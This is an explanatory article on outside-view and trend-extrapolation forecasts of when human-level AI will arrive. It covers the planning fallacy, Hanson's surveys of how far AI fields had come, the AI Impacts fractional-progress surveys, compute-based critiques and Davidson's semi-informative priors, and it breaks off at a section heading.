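# Trend extrapolation as an outside view that favors short AI timelines

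## What an outside view is, and how a trend becomes a date

An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases or on a measured trend, rather than on the details of how the thing being forecast works. An inside view is a forecast based on a model of that particular thing, including its parts, the people working on it, and the causes that will speed it up or slow it down. Both terms come from the psychology of judgment and are now common in the debate over AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. The debate is most often about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do.

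For years, mainly sceptics used the outside view in that argument, largely because of the economist Robin Hanson, who asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their fields had covered. More recently, forecasters have extended trends in computing power, test scores, the length of tasks AI can finish and the revenue of AI companies. Many of these extrapolations put human-level AI within years, or within a decade or two.

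### Origins in the planning fallacy

The distinction goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) for the US defence research agency. It separates two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information, or base-rate data, is about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional information.

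One result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after seeing many earlier ones overrun. This happens partly because many small risks combine into a large one. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65 percent, but a planner who considers them one at a time sees ten small risks. Planners who add a margin for delays rarely add enough, because they stay too close to their first guess. Kahneman and Tversky advised asking instead how long similar projects usually take.

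The best-known illustration is a story Kahneman tells in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Everyone, including the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, estimated between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

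The earlier teams Fox remembered formed a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. Their 40 percent failure rate was a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within that class. Together they give a baseline prediction, what a forecaster would predict knowing only the case's category. The forecaster then adjusts that prediction for whatever else they know.

Kahneman and Tversky also gave a rule for how far to adjust. Suppose a publisher has a hunch that a book will sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, and he can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Their index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so he should move 0.6 of the way from the average towards his hunch, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. A publisher whose picks were no better than chance would have an index of zero and should predict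 the average.

The textbook story proves little by itself, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. A study that used many cases gives better evidence. Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, described it in McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*. He and the economist Colin Camerer had people judge how similar a forthcoming film was to 40 others, using only a poster and a short description. Forecasts of box-office takings that combined these ratings with ordinary predictors such as budget missed by 25 percent on average. A studio head loosely estimated the average error of his own forecasts at 100 percent, and said he usually compared a new film with one or two earlier films at most.

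### Why the term came to suggest doubt about AI

A forecaster who follows the publisher's rule will almost never predict something outside the range of past cases. Kahneman and Tversky admitted this, but argued that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional. Human-level AI would be an exceptional outcome, so forecasters who started from a reference class tended to doubt that it was near.

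Two reference classes were readily available. One was past predictions about AI. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do, and many others were wrong too. The other was the much larger set of predicted upheavals of every kind, most of which never happened. Anyone who puts a claim of imminent human-level AI in either class starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence to raise it.

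Hanson (2005) put the argument to futurists early, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts. Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. Elsewhere in the thread, Hanson added that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

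How far this carries over to AI depends on whether AI has a reference class. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some problems were essentially unique, with little or no base-rate data. One of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukemia, for which they wrote that the expert has only singular information. Human-level AI looks more like the leukemia cure than like the textbook, since nobody has built it before and there are no earlier completions to count. Lovallo, by contrast, says that no one has yet brought him a problem for which he could not find a reference class, provided one is willing to abstract a little. But at a high enough level of abstraction, AI belongs to many classes, and they lead to different forecasts.

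### Whether a trend counts

People in AI debates commonly call extending a measured trend an outside view, but the founders of the idea were less consistent. Kahneman's team knew how many chapters it planned and how long the first two had taken, and it projected that pace forward. Kahneman calls this a mistaken use of the inside view, because the first chapters were easier than the rest and the team's commitment was probably at its peak. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, in a 2002 book review that Hanson quoted in his message, also classed trend extrapolation as an inside method. Yet Kahneman and Tversky used a trend in their own example of a long-range forecast by reference class. To predict England's share of the world market for a new transport technology in 2000, they suggested taking England's current shares across many technologies and adjusting them for the long-term trend in its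 trading position.

The length and breadth of the record seem to matter more than whether it is called an outside view. Two chapters by one team over one year are a weak basis for a forecast. A series that covers many years and many organisations is closer to a class of cases, and its slope already includes the effects of past delays, illnesses and failed projects, which planners leave out. But as with the textbook team's estimate, the work ahead may be harder than the work already measured.

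Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, is a well-known critic of the loose usage. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he listed from memory the things he had heard people call an outside view. The list included reference classes, trend extrapolation, averaging several methods by feel, nudging an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, deferring to surveys or markets, distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction, and appealing to a "prior" that may be nothing more than intuition. His list for the inside view was just as mixed. It also included trend extrapolation, for cases where the forecaster argues that this particular trend is the right one to extend. A prominent model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra was on both lists.

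Kokotajlo worried that people were giving other methods the good reputation that reference-class forecasting had earned. He guessed that only about a fifth of the people who used the term "outside view" had a reference class in mind. When someone says that human-level AI is unlikely "on the outside view", a listener cannot tell whether the speaker is relying on a dataset or only on a sense that the idea is strange. He opened the post with an unnamed person's claim that outside views are all we have, since nobody has ever seen AI take off to general human ability and beyond. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because an outside view would work well if there had been many such events to learn from. He proposed dropping both terms and naming the method in use. He did not object to the methods themselves, and said he loved trend extrapolation.

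One reviewer of the post wanted to keep the words, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and that is no reason to give those up. The reviewer thought it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his own proposal. Another reviewer thought the lists were mixed but reflected a real difference: people taking the outside view look for patterns in the evidence, and people taking the inside view look for mechanisms and causes. By that test trend extrapolation is an outside view, since a forecaster can extend a line without knowing what pushes it up. Kokotajlo's main point still holds, because the success of reference classes in predicting film takings is no evidence that extended trends predict AI. Trend extrapolation has to be judged on its own record.

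### From a trend to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a quantity to measure, a value of that quantity that will stand for human-level AI, and a rule for how the quantity grows.

Choosing which quantity to extrapolate usually involves some inside view. A forecaster who extends the growth of computing power assumes that computing power drives progress in AI, and a critic who rejects that assumption can reject the forecast without disputing the data. Another forecaster may extend the test performance of language models because they think it is closer to what is being forecast, but this also relies on a view about how AI works.

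No scale has a point marked "human level", and the definition of that endpoint can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put such machines to work, was 2116. Even with the definition held fixed, a change in how the survey framed the question could shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The survey collected expert judgments and involved no explicit extrapolation, but anyone extending a trend also has to define the endpoint before they can get a date from it.

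The remaining choice is the rule of growth, and the usual one is growth by a constant percentage. A quantity that grows this way has a fixed doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large. The date then follows from a short formula:

**years to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)**

The logarithm to base 2 is the number of times the present value must double to reach the threshold. Multiplying it by the length of one doubling gives the time in years.

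Suppose a town has 1,000 electric cars, up from 500 two years ago, so the doubling time is two years. A threshold of 32,000 cars is 32 times the present number, or five doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32). If the trend continues, the town will reach it in 2 × 5 = 10 years.

The same two counts also fit linear growth. The town gained 500 cars in two years, or 250 a year. If it keeps gaining cars at that rate, it will take 124 years to add the 31,000 more it needs.

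| Years from now | Cars, doubling every two years | Base-10 logarithm of that number | Cars, adding 250 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3.30 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3.60 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 8,000 | 3.90 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 16,000 | 4.20 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 4.51 | 3,500 |

AI forecasts often plot trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. On an ordinary chart, the doubling series curves upward ever more steeply. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, because its logarithm, shown in the middle column, rises by about 0.30 every two years. A straight line on such a chart therefore means constant percentage growth, in this case about 41 percent a year. Readers who mistake it for growth by a constant amount will badly underestimate later values.

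The formula is also more sensitive to an error in the doubling time than to an error of the same proportion in the threshold. If the threshold should have been 64,000 cars, reaching it takes one more doubling, which moves the date back two years. If the threshold was ten times too low, the date moves back between six and seven years. If the doubling time is three years instead of two, the wait grows by half, from 10 years to 15. The linear forecast is far more sensitive to the threshold than the doubling forecast is. Raising the threshold to 64,000 cars lengthens the linear wait from 124 years to 252.

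It takes a third measurement to tell which rule fits. If the town had 250 cars four years ago, the doubling rule fits; if it had none, the linear rule does. Even a long and clean record only shows how the quantity has grown so far. If the town has room for no more than 20,000 cars, growth will flatten out and the town will never reach the threshold of 32,000, although the early counts may look like steady doubling. Growth can also be faster than the trend predicts. In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter. If the next doubling took two years and each one after that took a tenth less time than the one before, the town would reach 32,000 cars in 8.2 years instead of ten.

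## Hanson's surveys of how far AI had come

Nobody can count progress towards human-level AI directly, so Robin Hanson asked people who had watched it for a long time to judge it. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he spoke at a conference of researchers who apply probability theory to AI. In a blog post the following week, *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the areas he knew best had come 5 to 10 percent of the way from where they were twenty years earlier to human-level ability. He had noticed no acceleration. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

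In the best demonstration he saw there, a program generated sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 2,247 video-sentence pairs and found the sentence true in 26.7 percent of them and about something salient in 7.9 percent. Hanson thought this impressive, given how hard the problem is.

This kind of judgement is a fractional-progress estimate, an expert's view of what share of the distance to human-level ability a field has covered in a given period. Over the next five years, Hanson collected more of these estimates at workshops, talks and private meetings. The table lists the ones he published. Most also appear in the *Hanson AI Expert Survey* by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on AI timelines. The table's last column assumes that each field keeps its average pace.

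| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Several conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticed | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
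| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
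| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

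Hanson wanted answers about each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. People who define a field in hindsight can include only the work that succeeded, which makes progress look fast. The older definition also includes the problems that nobody solved.

The answers are rough. Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, the search for values that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling, was already past human level two decades before. Kautz said that it was at human level then and had since passed it. Rossi, an expert in the closely related area of constraint reasoning, put progress there at 10 percent and slowing. In language, Kautz's figure is half of Cardie's, although he gave it three years later. The respondents had seen their fields' progress but had to guess how much was needed in total to reach human level, so two experts who agree about every result of the past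 twenty years can still give very different estimates.

The reports of acceleration also cluster in time. Nobody who answered in 2012 had noticed any. Of the four people who reported acceleration, three answered in 2015 or 2016 and placed it within the previous five years.

### From a share to a date

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, its pace is *f*/*T* a year, and a fraction 1 − *f* remains. At the same pace the remainder takes

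**years left = T × (1 − f) / f**

At a constant pace, a field that covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years has 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years to go, and one that covered 10 percent has 180. When the fraction is small, a slight change in it shifts the forecast a lot. Answering 4 percent instead of 5 adds 100 years, and hardly anyone can estimate progress that precisely.

Hanson concluded in 2012 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, "and maybe a great many centuries". In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he wrote that half of AI's subfields would need about two to four centuries to reach human level. That range is 20 years divided by 10 percent and by 5 percent, without subtracting the 20 years already past. He expected a broadly capable AI to take longer, since it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields, not just half.

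People asked directly when AI will arrive usually give a much earlier date. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained why he trusted the question about past progress more. He cited a psychological theory that people thinking about something abstractly and from a distance rely on simple ideas and overlook messy details. People asked "When will AI arrive?" tend to think this way. A researcher who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years, and is asked how much progress has been made on them, will remember the remaining obstacles. Hanson also pointed out that the direct answers conflict with each other. Respondents to one survey gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do most things, though he thought the job losses should follow closely from the ability. He qualified his own method by saying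 that past experience stops being relevant if the regime changes.

Even if the average wait for human-level AI is two centuries, it could arrive much sooner. If it depends on a single discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, a mean wait of 200 years implies a chance of half a percent a year, or about 10 percent over the next twenty years. If it instead takes thousands of small steps, delays on some are offset by quick progress on others, so the wait might be a tenth longer or shorter than expected but would hardly ever be only a tenth as long. Hanson thought AI was much closer to the second case. He took citations in every academic field, and the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800, as evidence that most innovation comes in small steps. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was a larger step than most, but thought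 it no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He was therefore confident that human-level AI would not arrive much earlier than the distant date his survey implied.

### A larger survey with shorter dates

Hanson's forecast of several centuries has a thin basis, the answers of about fifteen acquaintances and fellow speakers. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. Each named a subfield and said how long they had worked in it and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's rule to both sets of answers and counts the years from 2020. It assumes that human-level AI (HLAI) arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

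| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the subfield | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The figure of 372 years comes from Mitchell's answer alone. Her answer implies 400 years in total, and subtracting the 20 that had already passed by 2012 and the 8 from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372. For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts excluded people who said their subfield had already reached human level, which makes the median slightly longer.

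Respondents' experience explains part of the gap, as Hanson had suspected. He had asked only people with twenty years in a field. When AI Impacts applied the same filter, the median rose from 36 years to 142, though only eight people were left. The mix of fields differed too. Hanson's sample included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named.

Experienced researchers may give longer forecasts because most of the progress is recent. For example, a field might have covered 10 percent of the distance in twenty years, including 6 percentage points in the last five. A researcher who has been there for all twenty years reports 10 percent, and the rule gives 180 more years. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen the field cover 6 of the 96 points that remained at the time, which gives 75 more years. Under this explanation both reports are accurate,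 and the newcomer's forecast is the better guide if the recent pace lasts, while the veteran's is better if the last five years were unusually lucky.

The other reading is that newcomers overrate what they have seen. They missed the earlier booms, and the advances they remember are the ones that drew them into the field. AI Impacts leaves the choice open, but one of its results favours the first reading. Of all the respondents, 67 percent said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, including most of those in each experience group. In Hanson's sample, four of the nine who answered that question said the same. Another result in the AI Impacts survey is a reason not to rely on any of these figures. Answers from people who named machine learning as a whole imply 32 years to human level, while answers from people who named a narrow subfield imply 44. If machine learning as a whole reaches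 human level only when its parts do, the estimate for the whole field should not be the shorter one.

The survey also helps with a puzzle that Grace (2015) raised in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* Researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, but those Hanson asked said that their fields had come only 5 or 10 percent of the way in twenty years, with little sign of speeding up. These answers can hardly both be right. Grace suggested that Hanson's small sample might have included slow fields or people who are hard to impress, or that his conversational method led people to agree with him. Researchers might also expect progress in a few fast subfields to be enough for human-level AI. The cause could also be the planning fallacy, if people take an optimistic inside view when asked for dates and correct it when asked about past progress.

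In 2016, the two questions gave the same date for human-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave it an even chance by 2056, and extrapolating the fractional answers also gives 2056. If the planning fallacy were the main cause of Grace's puzzle, the answers should have differed again. The exact match is partly luck, since other ways of asking for a date produced other answers, but it suggests that the puzzle comes more from who was asked than from how they were asked. The match doesn't show which group to believe.

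### Steady progress from growing inputs

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, criticized the extrapolation itself. If a field moved 5 percent in twenty years, it did so while resources grew rapidly, with the computing power available for AI research rising perhaps a thousandfold. Extrapolating "at current rates" for 372 years therefore assumes that resources will keep growing too.

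Xu and Shulman calculated how much the computing used in the largest training run would grow over 372 years. If world output grew at 3.5 percent a year, the money available for the run would increase about 10⁵ times. The price of computation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and if that continued over the same period, a given sum would buy about 10⁴⁸ times as much. Together, these increases would allow 10⁵³ times more computing. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model they took as the frontier, used about 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, so the largest run in 2392 would use about 10⁷⁶.

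Xu and Shulman knew that such growth would break physical limits, and they used this to argue against the 372-year estimate. If human-level AI were that far ahead on the trend, it would take far more computation than evolution used to produce human beings. Evolution did this without a designer, so they concluded that the estimate must be wrong. The 142-year estimate from the eight experienced researchers of 2016 implies a run of about 10⁴³ operations, which Xu and Shulman called more arguable but still extremely high.

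They explained the mistake with a savings account. One dollar growing at 10 percent a year becomes $1 billion after about 217 years and $10 billion after about 241. A saver aiming for $10 billion might treat $1 billion as a tenth of the way and multiply the time taken so far by ten. That gives a total wait of 2,174 years, which is nine times too long. If the saver measures progress by the logarithm of the balance, a tenth of the way is $10, which takes 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives 240 years, which is about right.

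The same thing could happen with fractional progress. If a field's cumulative progress doubles every five years, it goes from 5 percent to 100 percent in log₂(20) = 4.3 doublings, or about 22 years, whereas the linear rule gives 380 years.

| Share covered so far | Years left, steady pace | Years left, doubling every 5 years | Years left, doubling every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 33 | 66 |
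| 5% | 380 | 22 | 43 |
| 10% | 180 | 17 | 33 |
| 20% | 80 | 12 | 23 |

Nobody measured those doubling times, and the table is not a forecast. But it does show that the answers Hanson collected fit dates in the 2030s about as well as dates in the 2390s. A field at 5 percent that doubles every five years was at about 0.3 percent twenty years earlier, so a researcher looking back would report progress of "about 5 percent". However, the same researcher should have noticed acceleration, because half of all the progress came in the last five years, and in 2012 nobody had. Grace suggested that people might think of steady percentage growth as a steady pace, and so not call it acceleration when asked.

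Xu and Shulman thought it likely that much of the progress comes near the end, and cited chimpanzees as evidence. Most people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90 percent of the way to human ability. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of the time evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90 percent of the growth in brain size. Hanson's explanation is that a few modest improvements in watching, imitating and speaking let humans accumulate knowledge over generations, and that a person without that knowledge would not be much cleverer than a chimpanzee. On his account, small changes in the brain still had a very large effect, as Xu and Shulman hold, but much of that effect came through knowledge that took a long time to accumulate.

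A defender of the long forecast can answer that what is missing may be an idea rather than computing power. If nobody knows how to build human-level AI with any amount of computation, then the 10⁵³ figure describes how much hardware would accumulate while people searched for the idea, not how much such an AI requires. The comparison with evolution would then no longer count against the forecast.

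That defence is awkward for Hanson, because he has tied progress in AI to growth in inputs. He has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, since researchers may always have plenty of good ideas that they cannot try until computers are fast enough. He has also measured how far AI has left to go in doublings of the world economy. At one doubling every fifteen years or so, the economy would double about twenty times in three centuries. If brain emulations arrived halfway through and made the economy double every month, he wrote, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. On that view, the wait is long because inputs have many doublings to go, and faster growth in inputs would shorten it.

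The two sides disagree about how much progress a doubling of inputs produces. If every doubling produces the same amount, then steady growth in inputs leads to steady progress, and Hanson's straight line is right, although it implies the 10⁵³ figure. If later doublings produce more progress than earlier ones, his line predicts progress that is much too slow.

### What has happened in the surveyed fields

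Language is the best test among the fields Hanson asked about because it has changed the most. Cardie's answer implies that natural language processing covers 1 percent of the distance to human level each year. At that pace, it would have gone from 20 percent in 2013 to 33 percent in 2026. Kautz's answer implies 15 percent in 2026 and human level around 2196.

In 2014 Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go. Some years later *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, graded AI researchers' forecasts of when particular milestones would be reached. Their median date for translation as good as a fluent amateur's was 2023, and the article did not yet count it as achieved. In April 2026 the economist Luis Garicano said in Persuasion's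 *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that translation "seems like a solved problem" and that AI already did routine writing, diagnosis and research tasks perfectly.

The linear forecast appears to be far off, even allowing that an economist's remark in an interview is not a measurement and that "perfectly" is generous. Software that translates and drafts documents on request is hard to reconcile with a field only 15 percent, or even 33 percent, of the way from where it was in the early 1990s to human ability.

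The other fields are harder to judge. Dollar's answer on grasping implies a wait of about two thousand years, and good translation software is not evidence about robot hands. A proper check would ask Hanson's question again of people who remember each field in the early 1990s. But Garicano's list does raise a problem with the survey's design. Hanson's respondents treated each subfield as if it progressed independently, and AI Impacts took the median of their answers. The tasks Garicano lists once belonged to separate specialities, and general-purpose language models now do many of them. When one method advances several fields at once, each field's past progress is a poor guide to its future progress.

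Hanson can reply that what a system can do in a demonstration is the wrong thing to measure. Some support for this comes from Garicano, who cites labour statistics showing that the amount of translation work has not dropped, even though translators were expected to be among the first to lose their work.

### Hanson's growth modes and his present view

Hanson also produced one of the most dramatic outside views of the coming century. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a curve to estimates of total world output over two million years. The early estimates, which are necessarily indirect, came from a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had joined standard output figures to older population estimates. Hanson then adjusted them for newer estimates of prehistoric population.

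The history of world output fits three periods of exponential growth well: hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied output by a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern holds, the economy in the next period would double about every 55 days, compared with every fifteen years now. The industrial period would last roughly eight doublings, enough to multiply output by a few hundred. At fifteen years each, these take 120 years, and several have already happened. Hanson concluded that the record "weakly suggests" a new period within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

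"Weakly" is the right word, since the record contains only two changes of mode. The paper's argument also does not depend on AI. Hanson extrapolated from the past in both the survey and the paper, yet he put human-level AI centuries away in the first and found weak evidence in the second that an economic break on the scale of the industrial revolution might come within a century. He reconciles the two with brain emulations, which would supply artificial workers without anyone first having to solve the problems that AI researchers work on.

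Since language models came into the news, Hanson has given a date earlier than his survey implies, though still a distant one. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, his answer to a magazine when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were getting attention, he put his median for human-level AI at roughly 2150. His uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He thought emulations were a bit more likely than language models to reach that level first.

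Hanson's reasons had also changed somewhat. In 1983, as a graduate student, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations, decided that human-level AI must be near, and left for Silicon Valley. He was wrong, and he says that such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. He now prefers to look at what the economy pays for. It pays far more for human workers than for machines, more for machines than for computers, and more for computers than for AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly.

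Both arguments should be weighed against recent evidence. People have been too impressed by demonstrations in the past, but *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that, over an 18-month period, almost every group of forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. AI's low share of income over past decades is weak evidence about the next decade if that share has begun to grow quickly.

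Hanson still expects that once human-level AI is as cheap to hire as human workers, the world will change more in five years than in the previous three hundred. A typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The whole economy doesn't double that fast because factories cannot make workers, which they could do with human-level AI.

More recently he has come to doubt that the present economy will last long enough to produce it. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* Hanson argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that falling birth rates will shrink both. He assumes growth for another thirty years and then a steady decline. If the economy doubles every *D* years while it grows and halves every *H* years while it shrinks, the whole decline yields as much output, and so as much innovation, as a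 further

**D × log₂(1 + H / D)**

years of growth would have. With *D* at 23.9 years and *H* at 60, that is about 43 years. Adding the first thirty gives 73 years' worth of innovation before a pause that could last centuries. Other assumptions about birth rates give him a range of roughly 60 to 90. He thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by then, which fits a median of 2150.

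His premise fits less well with the straight-line extrapolation of 2012. If innovation grows with the economy, and the share of the distance covered tracks the number of innovations, then a field's pace should also double every 24 years. A field that covered 5 percent in the last twenty years would then finish in about 77 more, rather than 380. That is too close to his deadline to tell whether the field would finish before it. He can defend the longer estimate by claiming that each further step towards human level takes more innovations than the last, but he would need an argument for this, and the survey does not contain one.

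In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson says his default expectation has reversed, from a fast-growing world economy to an economic decline that starts in about forty years and lasts several centuries. During the decline, he expects groups with many children and little interest in new technology, such as the Amish, to come to make up much of the population. He gives human-level AI an "off chance" of arriving before the decline.

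## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

Hanson's surveys relied on people's memories of progress. Three later forecasts, published between 2020 and 2024, rely mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is easier to count than progress, and it has grown so fast that a forecaster who measures progress against compute rather than calendar years usually gets an earlier date. Nobody can yet check the forecasts' final dates, but their assumed growth rates can now be compared with later estimates.

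### A rule for repeated failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021), a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what chance a person who knew almost nothing about how AI works should have given in 2021 to artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began with a meeting at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns how many researchers worked on AI, how much compute they used, and whether anyone has built AGI yet.

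A forecast can start from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Laplace applied to sunrises. Someone who has seen the sun rise on *N* days out of *N*, and knows nothing else, should assign a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) to its rising tomorrow. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. By the same rule, after 64 years of failure to build AGI, the chance of success is 1/66 in the next year and about 20 percent within the next sixteen.

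Davidson thought this far too high. Laplace's rule implies a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. Anyone familiar with how ambitious research usually goes would reject those odds. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83 percent, and with one-month trials it rises to 99 percent.

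His generalised rule replaces the even odds with a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, where the forecaster chooses *N*. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

**1 / (*N* + *n*)**

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. (A further setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The formula uses Davidson's preferred value, and other values he thought reasonable made little difference to his central estimate.)

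With a first-year chance of 1/300 and 64 failed years, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. If that year fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on down to 1/379 for 2036. The probability that all sixteen years fail is

**363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379**

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2 percent, which matches Davidson's table.

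| First-year chance | Chance within the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.52% |

Past failure lowers the estimate here less than people tend to assume. Sixty-four years without AGI reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone whose forecast for 2036 is much below 5 percent must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The six further years without AGI since Davidson wrote have hardly changed the estimate either, as the chance for the following sixteen years is 16/385, still 4.2 percent.

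The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimated from reference classes in Kahneman and Tversky's sense. The class he considered most informative was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he drew a cautious estimate of 1/300 from it as well as an optimistic one of 1/50. He had the best data on notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any given year, but he thought they resembled AGI the least. He took the rarity of technologies that transform work and society to suggest a ceiling of 1/130. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

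A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" for AGI and no sensible way to give it a probability. Davidson's report partly answers this with another model, in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so success in the first few years is very unlikely. If the chance of success in the first century stays at 25 percent, the chance by 2036 rises slightly, to 5.4 percent with two required achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because the model moves probability from the early years to later ones. The result still depends on the 25 percent, which is a judgement about how hard AGI is, but not on taking the first trial literally.

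### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

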